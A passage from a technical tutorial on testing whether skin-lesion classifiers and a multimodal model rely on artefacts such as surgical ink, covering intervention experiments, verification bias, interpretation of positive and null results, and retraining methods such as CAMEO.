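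Null classifiers are harder to make for OpenFlamingo, because nobody trained it specifically to diagnose skin lesions, so there are no labels to shuffle. Besides the 18 shuffled networks, Rahman and colleagues used 300 networks with a random final layer. The auditor can do something similar in a language model, with almost no extra computation, by measuring how the dots change the log-odds between pairs of words unrelated to disease, such as "wooden" and "metallic". Each pair's log-odds depend on the same final activations as those of "malignant" and "benign", but in a different direction. With 99 such pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. The auditor should divide each pair's effect by the standard deviation of its log-odds on real photographs, since some pairs will vary much more than others.

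## What a positive or a null result shows

A controlled experiment on one feature shows whether altering that feature changes the model's output. The attribution method either flagged the feature beforehand or did not, so there are four possible outcomes, each with different implications for the model and the method.

| Outcome | What follows about the model | What follows about the attribution method |
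|---|---|---|
| Flagged, effect | Its output depends on the feature, at least in these images | It was right about this feature, if it also gave the right direction |
| Flagged, no effect | Its output does not respond to this edit | It raised a false alarm, unless the edit failed to reproduce the feature |
| Not flagged, effect | Its output depends on a feature that the ranking gave no reason to test | It missed the feature |
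| Not flagged, no effect | Its output does not respond to this edit | It was right to leave the feature out, which is weak evidence if most features have no effect |

Purple ink was flagged in OpenFlamingo and affected its predictions. Rane and colleagues give an example of a feature that was flagged without being learned. They pasted a microscope lens into melanoma images from ISIC 2019 and audited a network trained on images without the lens. Across nine sets of audit images, the correlation between the lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. A linear probe, which measures how well a concept can be read from a layer's activations, assigned the lens up to 12% of the total importance. Their own method, ICON, which divides the variation in the activations jointly among the diagnosis and all the listed concepts, assigned it less than 1% in the last two layers.

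A network can react to an object it never saw in training. Nauta and colleagues retrained a classifier without coloured patches, and it still reacted to them. To show that a flagged object is a false alarm, researchers have to add it to an image and find that the score stays the same.

Janizek and colleagues found that Visual Concept Ranking (VCR) missed position in their benchmark on drawn shapes. An auditor who tested only VCR's top-ranked words would probably never test position.

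### Testing only the flagged features

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose level of PSA, a protein in the blood, is above a cut-off such as 4 ng/ml, so they have little information about cancer in men below it. In the paper's simulations, the usual corrections work badly when there are few false negatives.

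*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the reference test. If only patients with positive scans have the reference test, the scan's sensitivity looks too high, because nobody finds the cases it missed.

Suppose an auditor tests a method that flags 20 of 500 concepts, and experiments show that 16 of the 20 affect the classifier's predictions. The method's flags are 80% correct, but this figure doesn't show how many influential concepts the method missed. To estimate that number, the auditor tests a random 40 of the 480 unflagged concepts and finds that 2 affect predictions. That suggests the method missed about 24 influential concepts, so it caught roughly 16 out of 40, or 40%.

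This estimate is very rough. The 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 40 is 0.6% to 17%, which corresponds to between 3 and 81 missed concepts. The method may therefore have caught anywhere from 16% to 84% of the influential concepts.

The unflagged sample also provides a baseline for the 80%. If 30 of the 40 unflagged concepts had shown effects, the auditor could have picked concepts at random and been right 75% of the time. This could happen if the model reacts to almost any unusual object.

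Even a random sample of a word list can't reveal a feature that no word on the list describes. ICON gives a partial warning by reporting the share of a layer's variation that the listed concepts don't explain. A large unexplained share may mean that the list lacks something important, or that the layer encodes a listed concept in a way a linear method can't detect.

### The scope of a positive result

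If purple dots raise the score and sham dots don't, purple dots are enough to change this model's output on these images with this prompt. This refutes a claim that the model ignores purple marks, but the effect may not hold for other images or prompts.

Janizek and colleagues also tested their prediction about body site, and a face or scalp in the generated picture made OpenFlamingo-4B less likely to continue with "malignant". They write in their discussion that lesions on a face or scalp received lower malignancy predictions than identical lesions on plain skin, but the generated skin in their experiments contained no lesions. Finding out whether the model would also do this for a melanoma on a cheek requires testing it on photographs of facial melanomas.

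A change in the score may also leave the diagnosis unchanged. *CAMEO* (September 2026) includes a benign lesion for which a classifier's melanoma probability rose from 0.46 to 0.90, a log-odds increase of 2.36, when the researchers replaced the surrounding skin with a darker tone. The table shows the effect of the same log-odds increase on lesions with other starting scores, using a threshold of 0.50.

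| Probability before | Probability after | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.18 | Benign both times |
| 0.08 | 0.48 | Benign both times |
| 0.46 | 0.90 | Changes from benign to melanoma |
| 0.80 | 0.98 | Melanoma both times |

Only lesions whose scores start between about 0.09 and 0.50 cross the threshold. An effect that is large on the log-odds scale may therefore change few diagnoses if most scores are close to 0 or 1. A much smaller effect can change many diagnoses if the scores cluster just below the threshold.

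The dot experiment is further from a diagnosis, because the log-probability of "malignant" can rise while "benign" remains the more likely word.

The number of diagnoses a feature changes also depends on how often it occurs. Suppose a clinic takes 10,000 photographs, 1,000 of them with ink, and 6% of the inked lesions have scores close enough to the threshold for the ink to change the diagnosis. Ink then changes 60 diagnoses. If the same model were used in a phone app, ink might have the same interventional effect but change no diagnoses, because the app's users photograph unmarked moles.

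The result may not hold for the same classifier retrained with a different random seed. When Rahman and colleagues retrained their melanoma classifiers this way, the effect of pigmentation varied between copies of the same design with a standard deviation of 0.73 logits, about as large as the typical margin of error for a single classifier (0.72). A developer who updates a classifier should therefore repeat the experiment.

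Their classifiers also did much worse on generated images than on real ones. Those trained on ISIC 2020 had an AUC of at least 0.870 on real test images, but the classifiers separated generated melanomas from generated benign lesions with an AUC of 0.629 to 0.677. Such images can show what changes the score, but not how much a feature harms accuracy in a clinic.

A positive result for ink doesn't confirm the rest of a VCR ranking. In chest X-rays, VCR flagged "wiring", and the top images showed pacemaker wires and leads from heart monitors. The wires are a plausible shortcut, because doctors use such devices on patients they already think are ill. An auditor would still have to add or erase the wires to find out whether the model uses them.

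### Reading a null result

A null result for a flagged feature may mean that the attribution was false, but there are at least five other possible causes. It makes sense to start with the ones the auditor can check using scores from the original experiment.

A null result may mean that the experiment was too small to detect an effect. Rahman and colleagues found that making the pigment network atypical raised the melanoma logit by only 0.05 on average across six classifiers. But the 95% intervals for individual classifiers reached as low as −1.67 and as high as 2.16, so some of the classifiers could respond strongly in either direction. A narrow interval around zero, inside an equivalence margin fixed in advance, would rule out a strong response.

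A null result can also occur because the output was already at or near a limit. If the probability of "malignant" is 0.001, doubling the odds raises it by only about 0.001, and rounding may hide the change. Log-odds avoid this problem, but clipping them can hide a further rise. Rahman and colleagues clipped logits at ±15, which affected up to 4.38% of the generated images for one network design. The auditor should check the scores before the edit, then try an edit that ought to have a large effect, such as pasting in an obvious melanoma. If the score still doesn't change, the null result for ink is uninformative.

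Two opposing effects may have cancelled out. Dots might raise the score by 0.5 on half the images and lower it by 0.5 on the other half, giving an average of zero. Plotting the effect for each image would show this, because it would vary much more than the effect of the sham dots.

Effects can also cancel within each image, as they did when Rahman and colleagues increased the blood vessels and accidentally weakened other concepts. They had reason to look further because, on real images, blood vessels had the largest coefficient of the seven concepts for all six ISIC 2020 classifiers. They then found that the nine retrained classifiers also responded positively to the vessels. An auditor who suspects that an edit has two parts with opposite effects can best check by making each part separately.

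A drawn dot might not substitute well for a real tattoo, because VCR's "tattoo" vector might respond to the texture of ink on skin, which a flat purple disc lacks. To check, the auditor can compute a predicted "tattoo" score by applying the vector to the model's activations for the edited picture. If real ink raises the score by 0.10 and the dots raise it by only 0.01, the dots are a poor substitute. A concept vector made from regression weights suits this check even when its direction is misleading for estimating effects, because the regression fitted it to detect the concept.

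The feature may affect the prediction only when it is beside a lesion. For example, a model could have learned to associate ink with a doctor's concern about the mole next to it, so that ink on empty skin has no effect. The same marks should then have an effect when the auditor adds them to photographs of real lesions. Real surgical ink cropped from another photograph would suit this test, because it also addresses the problem with the flat discs.

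The attribution was probably false if a large experiment with real lesions finds no effect in any group of images, provided that the marks resemble the flagged feature and the model responds to other edits. This conclusion covers only the kinds of mark and image that the auditor tried, but that may be enough to stop worrying about ink in this model.

### A predicted absence

Janizek and colleagues correctly predicted positive results in three of the dot experiment's four conditions and a null result in the other, which used light skin and included labelled examples in the prompt. This pattern is better evidence than a single positive result because it conflicts with the simple rival explanation that any dark mark raises the score.

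Suppose that in each condition the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of reporting one that isn't there. If the VCR prediction is right, the chance of three positive results and the predicted null is

0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.49

If dark marks raise the score in all four conditions, the chance of the same pattern is

0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.10

The pattern is therefore almost five times as likely if VCR was right. The three positive results contribute nothing to this ratio, because both explanations predict them equally well. All of it comes from the null result, where the chances are 0.95 and 0.20. (Multiplying the chances assumes that the four results are independent. They share a model and many of the same pictures, so the true figures would differ.)

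The predicted null is stronger evidence when the experiment was more likely to detect an effect in that condition. With a 50% chance of detection, the ratio falls to 1.9, and with a 95% chance it rises to 19. An experiment too small to detect anything on light skin would produce the predicted null whether or not the prediction was right.

Even in a large experiment, the same pattern could arise because the labelled examples make the model less responsive to everything in a picture of light skin, including marks unrelated to ink. VCR's derivatives and the effect of the dots would then both shrink in that condition. The VCR prediction would be correct but not specific to ink. An auditor could test this by repeating all four conditions with green dots and with a drawn mole. If their effects also disappear on light skin when the prompt contains examples, the pattern reflects a general loss of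 responsiveness.

The dot experiment did not measure F1, so it can't show whether losing the response to ink caused OpenFlamingo's fall in F1 on light skin. The auditor could erase the ink from the real photographs of light skin and rerun the prompts with and without examples. If ink explains the fall, F1 without examples should drop towards F1 with examples.

### Acting on a positive result

For a multimodal model, the easiest response is to change the examples in the prompt. Janizek and colleagues suggest that developers may need to choose these carefully for the model to perform fairly across skin types. If the prompt has two malignant and six benign examples for each skin type, a developer could choose them so that one malignant and three benign lesions have ink. Ink would then be unrelated to the diagnosis within the prompt. The model may still associate ink with cancer because of its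 training, so the auditor would have to repeat the dot experiment with the new prompt.

Clinics can also remove the artefact, most simply by photographing the lesion before marking it.

Retraining takes more work, and *CAMEO* used attributions to guide it. Youssef Attia and Debasmita Mukherjee computed attribution maps for dermoscopic images from HAM10000, removed the part of each map where a ruler often appears, and used the brightest remaining areas as a rough outline of the lesion. They kept the outlined area, replaced the rest of each image with synthetic skin in various Fitzpatrick tones, and trained a new classifier on both the original and the edited images.

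To test the retrained classifier, the researchers put each of 150 lesions on six different backgrounds. The original classifier changed its diagnosis in 19.8% of the 900 cases, and the retrained one in 5.4%. For the lesion in the earlier example, the melanoma probability on the dark background fell from 0.90 with the original classifier to 0.09 with the retrained one.

The retraining clearly changed the classifier's behaviour, but the attributions may not have contributed much to the change. Another classifier, retrained with random backgrounds instead of realistic skin tones, correctly classified 81.6% of the test images with new backgrounds, compared with 81.0% for *CAMEO*. A simple brightness threshold also matched dermatologists' outlines of the lesions better than the attribution maps did (average overlap of 0.55 against 0.43, where 1 is perfect). Attia and Mukherjee have not yet tried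 combining the threshold with random backgrounds. That test would show whether the classifier's robustness depended on the maps at all.

The improvement was also measured on images edited in much the same way as the training images. On 100 real images of dark skin, accuracy rose only from 64% to 66%. A classifier trained on the full, unbalanced collection without background replacement got 82%. There is little evidence that *CAMEO* made diagnosis more accurate for people with dark skin, although it made the classifier less sensitive to edited backgrounds.

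The intervention showed that the classifier relied less on the background after retraining, but an auditor who looked only at the attribution maps might have concluded the opposite. On unedited images, the share of the map that fell inside the lesion dropped from 0.55 to 0.44.

### Training a model to give better explanations

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a developer can improve the maps without changing the model's behaviour much. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and trained networks to recognise the clothes. They added a shortcut (a coloured square in the corner, a particular type of background or a tint over the whole picture) that matched the correct answer in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They then tested the networks on pictures where the shortcut was random.

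One way they tried to discourage the shortcut was to penalise the saliency map during training:

loss = classification error + λ × share of the map outside the object

The weight λ controls how much the map contributes to the loss. A network can reduce this loss by learning to ignore the square in the corner. It can also change its gradients so that the map highlights the clothes while its predictions still depend on the square.

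Another approach left the map unchanged and trained the network on extra copies of the pictures that showed only the clothes. These copies lacked the shortcut, so the network had to learn to classify them without it.

Methods that acted on the map increased the share of the map that fell on the clothes by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy on the test pictures by at most 1.6 points. Training on the clothes alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the value of λ that gave the highest accuracy on the same test pictures.

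They also checked which part of the picture the networks used:

preference = accuracy with only the clothes visible − accuracy with only the shortcut visible

Training on the clothes alone shifted this preference towards the clothes most reliably when the shortcut was a square or a strongly predictive background. It helped less with the tint, which also covers the clothes. Ink beside a lesion is like the square, because a developer can remove it and keep the lesion. A colour cast from a camera is more like the tint, because it also covers the lesion and would remain if a developer removed everything else from the image.

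In one case, the repair seemed to succeed but the explanations became less accurate. With a square that matched the answer 95% of the time, a combination of the methods made the network more accurate and more reliant on the clothes, and moved the maps towards them. But when the researchers altered the pixels in order of importance, the maps predicted the network's responses less well than before the repair. The maps had apparently moved further towards the clothes than the network's behaviour had. Before the repair, the maps had often highlighted the square, which looked wrong but accurately showed what the network was using.

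These were artificial pictures of clothes, so the gains may not be the same size for skin images. But the results agree with *CAMEO* that changing the training images can change what a classifier responds to, even when the maps don't reliably show the improvement. After any repair, the auditor should repeat the intervention and include marks that were not used in the retraining, because the classifier may have learned to ignore only one edit.

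### Models without accessible gradients

Unlike VCR, an image intervention needs only the model's answers, so an outside auditor can run it on a commercial model such as GPT-4o. If the provider reports word probabilities, the auditor can calculate the log-odds of "malignant" against "benign" as usual.

If the provider returns only text, the auditor can compare how often the model answers "malignant" with and without the dots, but this takes more images. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40%, the auditor needs about 350 skin patches in each group, or fewer if the groups contain edited and unedited versions of the same patches. Asking about one patch 350 times would show only how the model responds to that patch.

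Researchers can therefore use an open model to find features to test on a closed one. For example, repeating the dot experiment on GPT-4o would show whether purple marks affect that model too, if OpenAI still offers the version that Xu and colleagues tested.
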